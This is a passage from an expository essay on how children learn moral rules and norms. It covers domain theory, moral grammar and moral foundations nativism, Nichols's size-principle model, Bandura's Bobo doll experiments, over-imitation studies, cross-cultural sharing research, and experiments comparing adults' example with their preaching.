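| An officer whips a sailor | 6 | 22 |
| Abuse of a prisoner | 1 | 15 |
| Hair-pulling | 4 | 14 |
| Hitting | 14 | 52 |

Many people therefore treated at least some harm as depending on authority. In another pair of stories, many thought it was acceptable for a ship's officer to whip a drunken sailor 300 years ago but not in 2004. However, most people still objected to four of the six acts in the table when nobody had forbidden them. Which version people read first also affected their answers in most of the stories, and the researchers couldn't explain why. All the participants were adults, so the results don't show that young children would give similar answers.

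Domain theorists can reply that permission sometimes changes the morally relevant facts. A soldier who volunteers for commando training may have agreed to rough treatment that the army allows. If the army has banned it, a sergeant who uses it is also disobeying an order. Paulo Sousa, Colin Holbrook and Jared Piazza (2009) repeated some of the stories and asked people to explain their answers. They concluded that people judge harm independently of authority when they also see injustice or a violation of rights. This narrows Turiel's claim, because harm alone is not enough to produce that judgment.

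MoralEdK12's *Social Domain Theory*, a guide for educators, says that domain theorists expect people to reason less consistently across situations than Kohlberg did. Many real situations involve both moral rules and conventions. Queueing is a convention, for instance, but someone who pushes in makes everybody else wait longer.

### Which conventions can people change?

The link between conventions and authority is also less simple than the pyjamas example suggests. A headteacher can tell children to wear blue instead of green, but if she chose a uniform that gave them a rash, they might reasonably object. In *Constraints on Conventions*, Dahl and Waltzer (2019) propose a constraint view, in which authorities or groups can change conventions only within limits set by other concerns, such as people's welfare.

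The constraint view makes the critics' examples less puzzling. A Hindu child who believes that eating chicken would harm her grandfather's soul has a reason to think her father can't permit it. If an American child finds spitting at the table disgusting, a teacher's permission won't change that. Children may be sorting rules by the reasons behind them, and hitting and wearing pyjamas may just be two unusually clear cases.

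But this flexibility makes the view harder to test, because researchers can nearly always think of a reason for someone's judgement after hearing it. They need to find out beforehand what people believe about an act's consequences. It would be even better to change those beliefs, as Zelazo's group did with the strange animal, and see whether the judgements change too.

Sackris goes further and doubts that moral judgement is a distinct kind of judgement. He thinks people's view of a rule probably depends more on the context in which they consider it than on its content. He may be right, but children would still need to have learned that a teacher can more easily make it acceptable to wear pyjamas than to hit someone.

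### Ways to learn the difference

A child who knew only which acts adults punish, or who only copied adults' disapproval, couldn't give the usual answers. The child would also need to know which disapproval depended on a rule. Turiel thinks children work out the difference themselves, largely by seeing what happens to victims. They could also learn it from what adults say, since a teacher who says "you hurt him" after one breach and "we don't do that here" after another has largely explained the difference.

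Internal reward could also explain the distinction if another person's distress is unpleasant to the child, because hitting would then feel bad whether or not an adult objected. In *Following My Head and My Heart*, Ball, Smetana and Sturge-Apple (2016) found that among 108 preschoolers, more empathic children judged moral breaches, but not conventional ones, to be more serious. Nichols similarly argues that children learn the content of rules from other people, but treat a rule as moral if breaking it triggers an innate emotional response. One of Kelly's results is hard to reconcile with this account. 74 per cent of people thought eating dead relatives at a funeral was OK in a foreign culture, compared with 56 per cent for a group in California. If the idea disgusted them, as Kelly and colleagues assumed, disgust didn't make them treat the rule as universal.

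The distinction also affects whom children expect to follow a rule. *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions* cites research in which three-year-olds enforced moral rules on everyone but conventional rules only on members of their own group. Few parents are likely to have praised a three-year-old for letting outsiders break a convention, so children probably work out for themselves at least some of what they know about who must follow a rule.

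## Innate moral structure or inference from examples

Children seem to know more about rules than anyone has told them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers treat Turiel's findings as support for nativism. Susan Dwyer argued in 1999 that parents hardly ever explain how moral rules differ from conventions, so children must supply part of the answer themselves. Her argument follows Chomsky's argument about language, known as the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. The sentences children hear are a limited and messy sample, and adults seldom tell them which ones would be ungrammatical, yet children end up with much the same grammar as everyone around them. Chomsky concluded that innate constraints limit the grammars a child will consider.

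### Distinctions that nobody taught

The legal scholar John Mikhail has developed the comparison with language in most detail. In *Universal moral grammar* (2007), he proposes that people are intuitive lawyers who unconsciously break an act down into causes, aims and side effects before they judge it. His best-known evidence is the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, someone can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, someone can stop it only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. In an online survey by Marc Hauser, Mikhail and others, about 85 per cent of people thought it permissible to turn the trolley, but only about 12 per cent thought it permissible to push the man. Most couldn't give a reason that explained the difference.

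Mikhail proposes that people follow two legal rules without being able to state them. One prohibits intentional battery, which includes pushing someone off a bridge. The other, the principle of double effect, sometimes permits an act that causes harm as a side effect if it does enough good. Diverting the trolley kills the person on the side track as a side effect, whereas pushing the man off the bridge uses his body as the means of stopping the trolley.

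Mikhail makes the strong claim that people have an innate moral faculty with its own concepts and principles, although local rules can vary as languages do. He also cites as evidence that young children pay attention to intentions, and that all languages seem to have words for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. He calls the overall support from this evidence modest.

Chandra Sripada objected that parents can simply teach children what they need to know. Mikhail replied in *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus* (2008) that Sripada was thinking of simple commands such as "share your toys", while even young children's moral knowledge is much more complicated. An analysis of recorded family conversations, cited in *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023), gives Mikhail some support. It found that parents rarely teach young children moral rules explicitly,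 and mostly just say "no!" or "don't!" when they do.

But the trolley survey tested people who had already spent years learning rules. Sandra Pellizzoni and colleagues (2010) found that most three- to five-year-olds also approved of diverting a threat and disapproved of pushing someone in front of it. The children may only have disliked the physical contact, which they could do without distinguishing a means from a side effect. Rules found in every society are also ambiguous evidence, because every society has to limit violence among its members. Prinz (2007), in *Is morality innate*, finds the evidence for an innate moral faculty unpersuasive. The theory still has supporters, including Mahlmann (2023), who uses the argument from the poverty of the stimulus in *The Mentalist Theory of Ethics and Law*.

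### A first draft of morality

Haidt, who wrote the stories about harmless but offensive acts, also thinks morality is partly innate, but that the innate part consists mainly of quick feelings. In *Intuitive ethics*, Haidt and Joseph (2004) propose that people are innately prepared to feel flashes of approval or disapproval about suffering, hierarchy, reciprocity and purity. Haidt, Jesse Graham and others later expanded this into moral foundations theory and added group loyalty.

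The claim of innateness is weaker here than in moral grammar. Haidt and Graham borrow the psychologist Gary Marcus's idea that genes provide a first draft of the mind, which experience then edits. Haidt and Joseph compare moral learning with fear. People easily learn to fear snakes, but it is very hard to make them afraid of flowers. Similarly, a child may need little or no teaching to respond to another child's distress, but a great deal to feel disgust at an idea her culture considers taboo. Adults can't create these emotional reactions from nothing, but they can tell the child a story about a cruel person, and she will probably feel sorry for the victim without being told to.

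Haidt and Joseph chose their list by consulting five works on human universals, cultural differences and the behaviour of other primates. Suffering, reciprocity and hierarchy came up in all five. They added purity, which did not, because of other research, including their own. This method can find widespread concerns but can't show that they are innate. Haidt and Joseph acknowledge, in describing the opposing view, that all cultures have to care for children, divide resources and settle disputes, and may have found similar solutions.

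Christopher Suhler and Patricia Churchland published the best-known critique in 2011. They complained that Haidt and his colleagues were unclear about what "innate" and "module" meant, and had not identified a brain mechanism that would fit the theory. Hardly anyone disputes that the brain has some structure before experience, but Suhler and Churchland thought the stronger claim, that each moral concern has its own innate module, conflicted with what neuroscientists know about how brains develop. They also thought the list of concerns was contrived, since others, such as industriousness and modesty, seemed to qualify equally well.

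Haidt and Joseph replied that psychologists can find evidence of a disposition before anyone knows how genes build it. That is reasonable, since people knew children are disposed to learn language long before they knew anything about the genes involved. Graham, Haidt and others later published criteria for a moral foundation. People must commonly care about it when judging others, react to it automatically, and do so in many cultures. There must also be an evolutionary explanation for it and evidence of innate preparedness. Preparedness is the hardest to demonstrate, but without that criterion, a concern that every culture happens to teach would also qualify. The heritability of moral attitudes doesn't settle the matter either, because heritability concerns differences between people, while the innate first draft is supposed to be something they share.

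Haidt and Joseph predict that some virtues, such as deference to people who are smaller, younger or weaker than oneself, would be nearly impossible to teach. Researchers could test preparedness by trying to teach children this rule of deference and the opposite rule, and seeing which they learn more easily.

Rottman and Kelemen (2012) told children about aliens who did odd but harmless things, such as putting sticks on their heads or filling a forest with balls of fluff. Children showed a robust tendency to call these acts wrong only when the researchers both induced disgust and told them that the acts were unnatural. The effect therefore depended on what adults said as well as on feeling, as Haidt and Joseph would expect. But the study didn't compare rules about purity with other kinds of rule, so it doesn't show that children are especially prepared to learn rules about purity.

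Moral foundations theory is also closer to shard theory than it first appears. A flash of disapproval could act as an internal reward or penalty, and the child could learn from it as Pope and Turner describe. The two theories would then differ only on what the innate circuits can detect.

### The size principle

The philosopher Shaun Nichols thinks children encounter more evidence about moral rules than nativists suppose. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, a 2016 paper by Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, proposes that people infer the scope of a rule from the examples they encounter, using a statistical principle that also helps explain how children learn words.

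May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, explains the idea with dice. A friend randomly picks one of several dice, which have between six and ten sides, and rolls it twelve times out of your sight. She reports a number below six every time. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls, but the ten-sided one would probably have produced a higher number by now. Any particular run of twelve low numbers is about 460 times as likely with the six-sided die as with the ten-sided one.

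The same reasoning applies to rules. If h is a possible rule, |h| is the number of cases that would break it, and n is the number of examples the learner has seen, the probability of those examples under h is

(1/|h|)ⁿ

Suppose a girl is trying to work out her father's rule about toys on the floor. There are four toys she might put there herself, and eight she might leave where her brother dropped them. A narrow rule, "don't put toys on the floor", covers only the first four cases, while a broad rule, "don't let toys stay on the floor", covers all twelve. Her father objects three times, always to something she has put there. The probability of those three examples is (1/4)³, or 1 in 64, under the narrow rule and (1/12)³, or 1 in 1,728, under the broad one. The examples are therefore 27 times as likely under the narrow rule. If she first thought the two rules equally likely, she should now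 be about 96 per cent confident in the narrow one.

Suppose the rule is about injuries instead of toys. If adults object when children hurt someone, and never when they merely fail to prevent an injury, a child should infer that the rule forbids doing harm but not allowing it. She needs neither an innate rule that distinguishes the two nor a reward. A scolding is unpleasant, but she uses it here only as information about the rule, so she would draw the same conclusion if she overheard her father scolding her brother.

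May shows how Nichols extends this to the principle of double effect. A child might intend to make a classmate cry in order to create a diversion, or might set off a fire alarm for another reason, knowing that the noise will make him cry. Harms that people intend are a subset of the harms they foresee, so a learner who has seen only intended harms condemned should prefer the narrower rule, which prohibits only those. A single clear example of someone being condemned for a harm they didn't intend would show her that this rule is wrong. Her father might scold her, for instance, for leaving her brother's toy on the floor.

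The calculation also assumes that the father's examples are a random sample of what his rule forbids. This is questionable because a child hitting someone is easier to notice than a child standing by. If he would comment only on things she did, whichever rule he had in mind, his examples would be equally likely under both rules, and she should learn nothing from them about which was right.

### Ribbons, barns and mice

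Nichols and his colleagues showed adults examples of people breaking an unfamiliar rule and asked which other cases broke it too. According to *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the experiments, adults who had seen only examples of someone causing an outcome did not apply the rule to someone who failed to prevent it. Adults applied the rule to failures to prevent the outcome only if the examples included such failures.

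One example of someone causing the outcome was enough for people to prefer the narrow rule. The size principle doesn't easily explain this, since a single example in the toy case favours the narrow rule by only 3 to 1. People might have an innate bias towards rules about what one does. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that people learn the bias because most of the rules they meet are of this kind. Similarly, if you open several bags of marbles and find that each contains only one colour, you can guess the colour of all the marbles in a new bag from just one. Ayars and Nichols found that the bias shifted after people had learned other rules in the experiment. That fits their explanation, but experience could also shift an innate bias.

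Partington and colleagues also tested children, but they studied how people decide whom a rule applies to. Their participants, 480 adults and 120 children aged five to eight, saw an island inhabited by two imaginary groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, and then saw four members of one group break a rule by wearing a ribbon. The size principle implies that four examples from a small group are stronger evidence that the rule applies only to that group than four from a large one, because a rule for everybody would probably have produced some examples from the larger group too.

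Adults applied the rule to the other group 28 per cent of the time when the examples came from a fifth of the islanders, and 48 per cent when they came from four-fifths. Group size also affected seven- and eight-year-olds, who limited the rule to the group they had seen breaking it in 33 per cent of usable trials when that group was small and 18 per cent when it was large. Five- and six-year-olds seldom limited the rule in either case, although the rules they stated in their own words showed some sensitivity to group size.

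This is hard to reconcile with Nichols's theory, since children distinguish moral rules from conventions well before they are seven. But Tamar Kushnir, one of Partington's co-authors, had earlier found that three- and four-year-olds make a similar inference about what people like. If someone repeatedly takes blue flowers from a box that contains mostly red circles, young children conclude that she prefers blue flowers. Children this young may be able to make the statistical inference but assume that rules apply to everyone.

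The adults' answers are also far from what the model predicts. With equal starting odds, it predicts they would apply the rule to both groups less than 1 per cent of the time when the examples come from the small group, and 29 per cent when they come from the large one. Partington and colleagues suggest that people start out biased towards inclusive rules. But no single bias fits both conditions, because if the percentages reflect how confident people were, the starting odds in favour of an inclusive rule would have to be about 240 to 1 in one and only about 2 to 1 in the other. People's answers shifted in the direction the size principle predicts, but much less sharply, perhaps because they didn't think the examples were a random sample.

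Mikhail and Nichols later worked together on how people judge actions that no rule mentions. In *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023) taught adults rules about which barns mice on a farm may or may not enter. When adults learned that mice were allowed into the red and yellow barns, they thought the green barn was off limits, rating its permissibility at 1.9 out of 6. When they learned that the red and yellow barns were forbidden, they rated the green barn at 5.7.

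In preliminary results from 103 children aged four to six, older children were more likely than younger ones to infer that whatever the rules didn't forbid was allowed. If mice *had* to visit the red and yellow barns, adults leaned slightly towards letting them visit the green one too, while children concluded that they couldn't. These differences suggest that such principles aren't fully in place by age four, though younger children may also have found the questions harder to follow.

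### What the learner has to bring

A learner can't compare two rules unless she can think of them. To consider "don't hurt people" and "don't let people get hurt", she must already understand people, causes and harm, and the difference between doing something and failing to prevent it. Nichols doesn't explain how children acquire these concepts, and nativists can reply that the candidate rules already contain much of what they call moral grammar. They can also accept that statistical learning could produce the right distinctions but doubt that real children hear the right examples.

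The size principle isn't enough to choose a sensible list. The girl might also consider a rule against putting only those three toys on the floor. That rule covers three cases, so the probability of the examples under it is (1/3)³, or 1 in 27, which is higher than the 1 in 64 for the narrow rule. She has to start out thinking such a rule is unlikely, or she will never generalise.

May also questions how much the theory explains. Nichols argues that parents usually tell children the rules, and that it would be perverse to train a child like a rat. May partly agrees, but notes that parents rarely list the exceptions. Children may learn that white lies are acceptable partly because nobody punishes them for telling one and partly because other people's white lies don't hurt them much. May also points out that many ordinary wrongs are failures to act, such as unpaid debts and forgotten birthdays,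 so a theory of moral learning has to explain broad rules as well as narrow ones.

*Learning social rules* raises a different problem, which is that moral rules are supposed to have a purpose. A child who asks why her father wants the toys off the floor may realise that people trip over them no matter who dropped them. She would then have a reason to adopt the broad rule even though all her examples favoured the narrow one.

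A child who learns a rule also needs a reason to care about it. An anthropologist can infer from examples what a village forbids without feeling obliged to comply. Nichols argues in his book *Rational Rules* that having a rule in mind brings some motivation to follow it. He would presumably add that the anthropologist doesn't think the village's rules apply to her. Schmidt and Rakoczy (2023) report that young children pick up norms quickly and actively enforce them, which suggests that they care about rules as well as knowing them. If Nichols is right, people have an innate motive to follow rules, but not innate moral rules. A shard theorist could say instead that the child learns the rule by prediction and comes to care about it through reward. The experiments with Glerks and mice don't test which explanation is right, because the researchers asked what the rules were and never gave anyone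 a reason to break them.

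## Learning conduct and norms by watching others

Outside the laboratory, children often see other people doing things, and nobody tells them whether a rule applies. In the early 1960s, Albert Bandura and his colleagues at Stanford University tested how much children learn by watching others, and whether they need a reward to do so. Observational learning is psychologists' term for acquiring a behaviour by watching another person, without performing it or being rewarded for it.

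### The inflatable clown

Bandura, Ross and Ross (1961) studied 72 children aged three to five at a university nursery school. They sat 24 of them, one at a time, in the corner of a room with potato prints and stickers. In the opposite corner, an adult sat on a five-foot inflatable Bobo doll and punched its nose, hit it on the head with a mallet, threw it in the air and kicked it, while shouting things like "Sock him in the nose". Another 24 children saw an adult quietly play with a construction set and ignore the doll, and the last 24 saw no adult. The children had no chance to join in, and nobody rewarded them or the adult.

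The experimenter then took each child to a different room, let her start playing with some attractive toys, and annoyed her by saying that they were for other children. The child spent the next 20 minutes in an adjoining room with a smaller Bobo doll, a mallet, dart guns, crayons and a tea set, while observers watched through a one-way mirror. All but two of the children who had seen the attack copied some of its unusual features, while about 70 per cent of the others copied none. About a third also repeated harmless remarks the adult had made, such as "He keeps coming back for more". No child in the other two groups said these things, so the children who had seen the attack weren't just more excited.

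A Bobo doll is made to be hit, so punches are poor evidence that children were imitating the adult, and the three groups punched the doll about equally often. Bandura and his colleagues had expected this, so they had the adult do unusual things and counted the children's copies of those acts separately. Popular accounts sometimes blur the difference between copied acts and other aggression. The Association for Psychological Science's *Bandura and Bobo* describes children inventing new attacks, such as aiming a toy gun at the doll, but the original experiment found no reliable difference between the groups in aggressive gun play. The novelty of the toys may also have mattered, since Brian Kniveton and Geoffrey Stephenson (1970) found that children who had already played with such toys copied less of what they saw in a film.

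Seeing an adult play calmly also had an effect. Girls who had seen the calm adult used the mallet aggressively 0.5 times on average, compared with 13.1 times for girls who had seen no adult.

### Knowing how and choosing to

Bandura's 1965 experiment matters more for the question of reward. He showed 66 children from the same nursery school a film of an adult attacking a Bobo doll. The film had one of three endings, described in Macmillan's textbook on child development. In one, a second adult gave the attacker sweets and a drink and praised the "championship performance". In another, the attacker was scolded. In the third, the attack had no consequences. Each child then spent time alone with a doll and other toys. Children who had seen the attacker punished copied fewer of the attacks than children in the other two groups.

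When an experimenter then offered the children juice and stickers for showing what the adult in the film had done, the difference between the groups disappeared. According to UTEP's *Albert Bandura*, children who had seen the attacker punished had learned as much as the rest but had held back from showing it. Boys had copied more than girls when left alone, but most of that gap also closed once the children were offered rewards.

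Bandura concluded that acquiring behaviour is different from performing it. A child acquires an act when she becomes able to reproduce it, and whether she performs it depends partly on what she expects to happen. The simple update rule can explain performance, because a child who expects a scolding gives the act a low V. It can't explain how she learned a sequence of movements she had never made. The stickers can't explain this either, because they came after the film and could only bring out what she already knew.

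Bandura's experiments became the main evidence for learning without reinforcement because they separated learning a new act by watching from using someone else's behavior as a cue for a familiar one. Neal Miller and John Dollard had shown in 1941 that children would learn to follow a leader to one of two boxes if they found a reward there. In *Social Learning Theory*, Bandura (1971) objects that the leader only showed the children where to go, and that a light over the correct box would have worked just as well. The children already knew how to walk to a box. Bandura's own experiments used acts that children were unlikely to have put together before.

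Macmillan's introductory psychology textbook describes a precedent in research on rats. Edward Tolman had let rats explore a maze without food and found that once he put food at the end, they soon ran it about as well as rats he had fed there all along. Such learning is easier to test in people, because you can ask them what they have learned. A person who has watched someone walk through a maze can list the left and right turns before taking a step.

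Bandura divides learning from a model into four parts. The child has to pay attention, remember what she saw, be physically able to do it, and have a reason to do it. Reward clearly matters for the last part, and it can also help with the first two if she knows in advance that copying will earn a prize. But Bandura, Joan Grusec and Frances Menlove (1966) found that when children watched a film intently in a darkened room, telling them about a prize beforehand made no difference to how much they learned, since they were already paying full attention.

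These results don't show where the tendency to copy comes from. In 1961 Bandura and his colleagues assumed that adults had rewarded children for copying in the past, and that the children had then begun to copy new adults too. If so, a child could learn a particular attack without being rewarded for it, even though earlier rewards had taught her to copy people in general.

### What hitting a doll can measure

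Another objection is that hitting a doll isn't aggression, since it hurts nobody. The narrator of the film in Macmillan's *Bandura's Bobo Doll* replies that simulated targets are good enough for measuring learning, and that one would not test a bombardier by having him bomb San Francisco. This reply successfully defends the claim that children learned how to attack the doll, but the experiment doesn't show that they came to value attacking anyone. A child who reproduces an attack for a sticker may disapprove of it, just as a bombardier who hits a practice target may refuse to bomb a city.

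The experiments were also short. ShortCutsTV's *Bandura, Ross & Ross (1961) then and now* (2017) notes that the original study didn't test whether the effects last, and cites later research in which the effects of violent videos wore off very quickly. That research measured general aggression, for example by how much hot sauce people gave to someone who disliked spicy food. Memory for particular acts lasts longer. When David Hicks (1965) retested children about six months after a single film, they could still reproduce some of what they had seen. So a child may soon stop feeling aggressive but remember for months how to attack the doll, and neither result is much evidence about her values.

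### Copying steps that do nothing

Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten (2005) tested whether three- and four-year-old children in Scotland and young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda would copy unnecessary steps when getting a reward out of a box. An adult pushed a stick into a hole at the top of the box, then used it to get the reward from a hole at the front. A false ceiling separated the top hole from the reward, so the first step was unnecessary. When the box was opaque, both children and chimpanzees tended to copy both steps. When it was transparent and they could see the stick hitting the false ceiling, the chimpanzees mostly skipped the top hole, but the children still used it.

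Children tend to copy even the steps of an action that plainly do nothing towards its goal, while chimpanzees tend to leave them out. Psychologists call this copying over-imitation. A child has to learn many things whose purpose she can't see, such as washing her hands before she eats, so she would often go wrong if she left out every step that looked pointless. *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* (2017) reports that researchers have linked the lack of over-imitation in other animals to how little they build on their predecessors' inventions, though it adds that limited mental abilities could also be the reason.

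Derek Lyons and two colleagues (2007) argued that children copy useless steps because, when they see an adult deliberately act on an unfamiliar object, they automatically assume that the action is needed. The researchers first trained three- to five-year-olds to spot pointless actions, such as tapping a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid, and praised them when they did. The children then watched an adult open new puzzle boxes with some unnecessary steps, and copied those steps even after the adult told them not to do anything silly or extra. They copied less when the useless action was on an object that didn't touch the one holding the prize.

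A simple reward account has trouble explaining why the children in the experiment copied useless steps, because the adult had praised them for noticing such steps and never for copying them. A behaviourist could reply that a few minutes of praise can't outweigh years of reward for copying adults.

Some later experiments support the idea of causal confusion. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* (2021) discusses an experiment in which an adult circled a bottle with a piece of string, which did nothing, and then got the reward out with a hook made from a pipe cleaner. Children copied the useless step less than in experiments where the adult used one tool for both steps. Children who see a tool used for a useless step and then see it get the reward out may reasonably think that everything done with it was useful.

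Confusion about which actions are necessary can't fully explain why children over-imitate. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* (2014) used familiar objects so that children could see which actions were unnecessary. Sixty-two per cent still copied at least one unnecessary action, and older children did so more than younger ones. Children who had copied an unnecessary action also rated it as sillier than those who had not, which is the opposite of what one would expect if they had copied it because they thought it was useful.

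Another explanation is affiliation, where children copy to get on with the person they are copying. Mark Nielsen and Cornelia Blank (2011) had preschoolers watch two adults open a box, one with unnecessary steps and one without. The children copied the unnecessary steps more when the adult who had used them stayed in the room than when the other adult did. Since the children had seen that the box opened without those steps, they were probably trying to do it the way the person in front of them did.

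However, people also over-imitate strangers who take no notice of them. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, disguised a puzzle box as an exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo. As a visitor approached, a researcher posing as another visitor got the reward out using both useful and useless actions. Most of the children and most of the adults who then tried the box copied every useless action, though nobody had tried to teach or pressure them. They may have reasoned that this way worked and that it wasn't worth figuring out which steps to skip.

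The third explanation is that children think they are learning how a task is supposed to be done. Ben Kenward (2012) showed preschoolers an adult using an unnecessary step and then had a puppet leave it out. Many of the children objected. A child who only wanted to please the adult would have little reason to correct a puppet. The children could still have objected because they thought the step was needed, but Stefanie Keupp, Tanya Behne and Hannes Rakoczy (2013) found that children objected more when the adult had presented the actions as a named activity than as a way to get a result. Children probably copy for different reasons in different tasks, but only this explanation explains how they go from copying an action to expecting it of others.

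Over-imitation also varies between societies. Richard Berl and Barry Hewlett (2015) gave a puzzle box to children of the Aka, hunter-gatherers in the Central African Republic, and of the Ngandu, their farming neighbours. Among the children who got the reward, 60 per cent of the Aka did so in their own way instead of imitating, compared with 15 per cent of the Ngandu. Aka adults copied far more than Aka children. So even if evolution has prepared children to over-imitate, experience still strongly affects when they do it.

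### From what people do to what they should do

The children in Bandura's first experiment judged the behavior they saw as well as copying it. After a woman attacked the inflatable clown doll, one child remarked that "Ladies are supposed to act like ladies", though presumably nobody had ever told the child that women shouldn't hit such dolls.

Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello (2008) studied how early children make such judgements. An adult taught two- and three-year-olds a simple new game and played it with them. A puppet then asked to join in and made a mistake. Children of both ages objected or tried to correct the puppet more often than when it did the same thing in a context where that wasn't a mistake. The three-year-olds were more explicit, saying things like "It doesn't go like that!" The children lost nothing by the puppet's mistake, and the adult had not asked them to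 enforce the rules.

In that experiment an adult had taught the game, so the children had good reason to think it had rules. Marco Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) removed the teaching. Three-year-olds watched an adult do something new with an object, either as if she knew the activity or as if she were making it up. When a puppet then did something different, the children objected more if the adult had seemed to know the activity. Schmidt and other colleagues (2016) then found that three-year-olds would infer a norm from an adult's single action, even when the adult gave no sign that there was one, and would object when a puppet didn't do the same. Schmidt and his colleagues call them "promiscuous normativists" because they find norms where there are none.

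Seeing an adult do something once is very little evidence of a rule that everyone must follow, because the adult would have been just as likely to do it if they had merely felt like it. The children must therefore have already expected that people should do what adults do on purpose. That fits the finding by Partington and colleagues that five- and six-year-olds seldom limited a new rule to the group they had seen breaking it. The expectation could be innate, or children could have learned it in their first three years, when adults usually did have a right way to hold a spoon or put on a coat.

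It is less clear what the protests mean. A child who tells a puppet it is playing the wrong way may think it has made a mistake, like calling a cat a dog, rather than done something bad. The puppets in these experiments also tend to be newcomers who obviously need help. But children also correct other children, and not only in the West. Patricia Kanngiesser and colleagues (2022) taught a sorting game to 376 children aged five to eight in eight societies, some large and industrial and some small and rural. Children often stepped in when another child appeared to break the rules, and did so more than when the other child followed them. This was true in every society, although in some the children spoke up and in others they relied more on gestures or moved the pieces themselves.

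All these rules were conventions. A child who can infer a rule about sorting blocks from an adult's action could also learn by watching that people don't wear pyjamas to school, but this wouldn't explain why she treats hitting differently.

### Sharing in different societies

If children learn norms from the people around them, children in different societies should become less alike as they get older. Bailey House, Joan Silk and colleagues (2013) tested this with 326 children aged 3 to 14 and 120 adults from six societies: the Aka, the Himba of Namibia, the Shuar of Ecuador, the Martu of Australia, villagers in Fiji, and people in Los Angeles. In one game, a child could take two pieces of food and leave another child with nothing, or take one and give the other child one. In another game, the child got one piece either way and only decided whether the other child got one too.

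When sharing meant giving something up, children in all six societies shared less as they approached middle childhood, which begins at about six. After that, the societies diverged as children began to behave more like the adults in their own society. When children could share without giving anything up, they shared more as they grew older, and the societies differed little.

Praise does not easily explain the early decline, because few parents set out to reward four-year-olds for becoming less generous. The decline also counts against the idea that children begin selfish and adults steadily train them to share. The later divergence fits norm learning well, but it would also appear if adults in more generous societies rewarded sharing more. The study tested each child at only one age, so it didn't track individual development. Its 326 children were spread over six societies and twelve years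 of age, an average of fewer than five per year of age in each society, so the shape of any one society's curve is uncertain.

Peter Blake, Katherine McAuliffe and colleagues (2015) tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. One child in each pair could accept a division of sweets or reject it, in which case neither child got any. In all seven countries, children came to reject divisions that gave them less than the other child. Older children also rejected divisions that gave them more, but only in Canada, Uganda and the United States. Children may therefore come to object to getting less with little influence from culture, but their willingness to give up an unfair advantage seems to depend much more on where they grow up.

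To study norms more directly, House and colleagues (2020) asked adults in eight societies which choice in a costly sharing game was right. The societies included the Hadza of Tanzania, Tannese islanders in Vanuatu, and city-dwellers in Germany and India. The adults' answers predicted what other adults in their society did. The researchers also gave children new information about which choice was right before they played. Young children mostly ignored it, but children began to follow it in middle childhood, at about the age when their ordinary sharing began to differ from one society to another. This change was similar across the societies.

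That timing suggests that children everywhere become more responsive to norms at about the same age, then diverge because their societies' norms differ. Yet three-year-olds readily tell a puppet what it should do, so children may know a norm, and even enforce it, for several years before they will give up food to follow it themselves. An older child who gives up food after hearing that this is right may only be doing what an adult seems to want. To find out whether she has come to value sharing, researchers would need to see whether she still shares weeks later without an adult's reminder.

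## Whether children follow what adults do or what adults say

Adults usually both tell children to share and share in front of them, so it is hard to know which influences the children. In the 1960s, American psychologists separated the two by having some adults give away their winnings while recommending greed, and others keep everything while recommending generosity.

### The bowling game

In most of these experiments, a child and an adult took turns at a miniature bowling game, and both won gift certificates or tokens that they could put in a nearby donation box for poor children. The child watched what the adult did with his winnings and later played alone. In Rosenhan and White's *Observation and Rehearsal as Determinants of Prosocial Behavior* (1966), the adult donated half each time he won. Children who hadn't seen him donate gave nothing when they played alone. Toddlers picking up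 pegs needed only an opportunity to help, but these nine- to eleven-year-olds apparently had no such strong urge to give.

In *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, Bryan (1968) compared how an adult's example and an adult's words affected 91 children. Each child saw an adult donate or refuse to, and heard the adult urge charity, urge greed or talk about something neutral. More children donated if the adult had donated, but what the adult said made no difference. The children gave no sign of being put off by an adult whose words and actions conflicted.

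James Bryan and Nancy Walbek (1970) repeated the experiment in several versions and also asked the children what they thought of the adult. Again, the adult's example affected donations and the preaching did not. The preaching mainly affected what the children said about giving and how they judged the adult. A child who saw an adult preach charity but not practice it could therefore learn to speak well of giving while keeping her own winnings.

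J. Philippe Rushton's 1975 experiment is the best known because he tested the children again two months later. The psychologist Adam Grant described it in a newspaper article quoted in The Dish's *The Kids Are All Righteous* (2014). Rushton gave 140 schoolchildren tokens for winning a game, which they could keep or share with a child in poverty. Before deciding, they watched a teacher figure play generously or selfishly, then heard the adult preach giving, taking or neither. According to Grant's figures, children who saw a generous adult gave 85 per cent more than the norm, whether the adult preached generosity or didn't preach at all. If the generous adult preached selfishness, they still gave 49 per cent more than the norm. Children who saw a selfish adult gave less, whatever the adult said.

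Mockingbird's *Moral Children and the Parents Who Praise Them* (2014) quotes Grant as saying that, at the two-month test, children who had seen the adult give in silence were 31 per cent more generous than those who had seen the same gift and also heard a sermon. The experiment was too small to show that preaching spoils a good example.

### What twenty children can show

Rushton had six combinations of example and preaching and a comparison group, so 140 children make about 20 in each. The difference between two groups of 20 has a margin of error of roughly

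1.96 × √(2/20) ≈ 0.62 standard deviations

in either direction. The 31 per cent gap at two months compares two such groups, and chance could easily produce a gap in percentages that looks impressive. The comparison of preaching generosity with preaching selfishness is somewhat better, because each was heard by about 40 children, which brings the margin down to 0.44. Even so, a sermon could have had about as large an effect as parent training has on conduct problems, and Rushton might well have missed it.

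Bryan's groups were even smaller, with about 15 children each. He found that the adult's example changed how many children donated but did not reliably change how much they gave. Being able to count either donors or donations gives an experimenter two chances of finding an effect.

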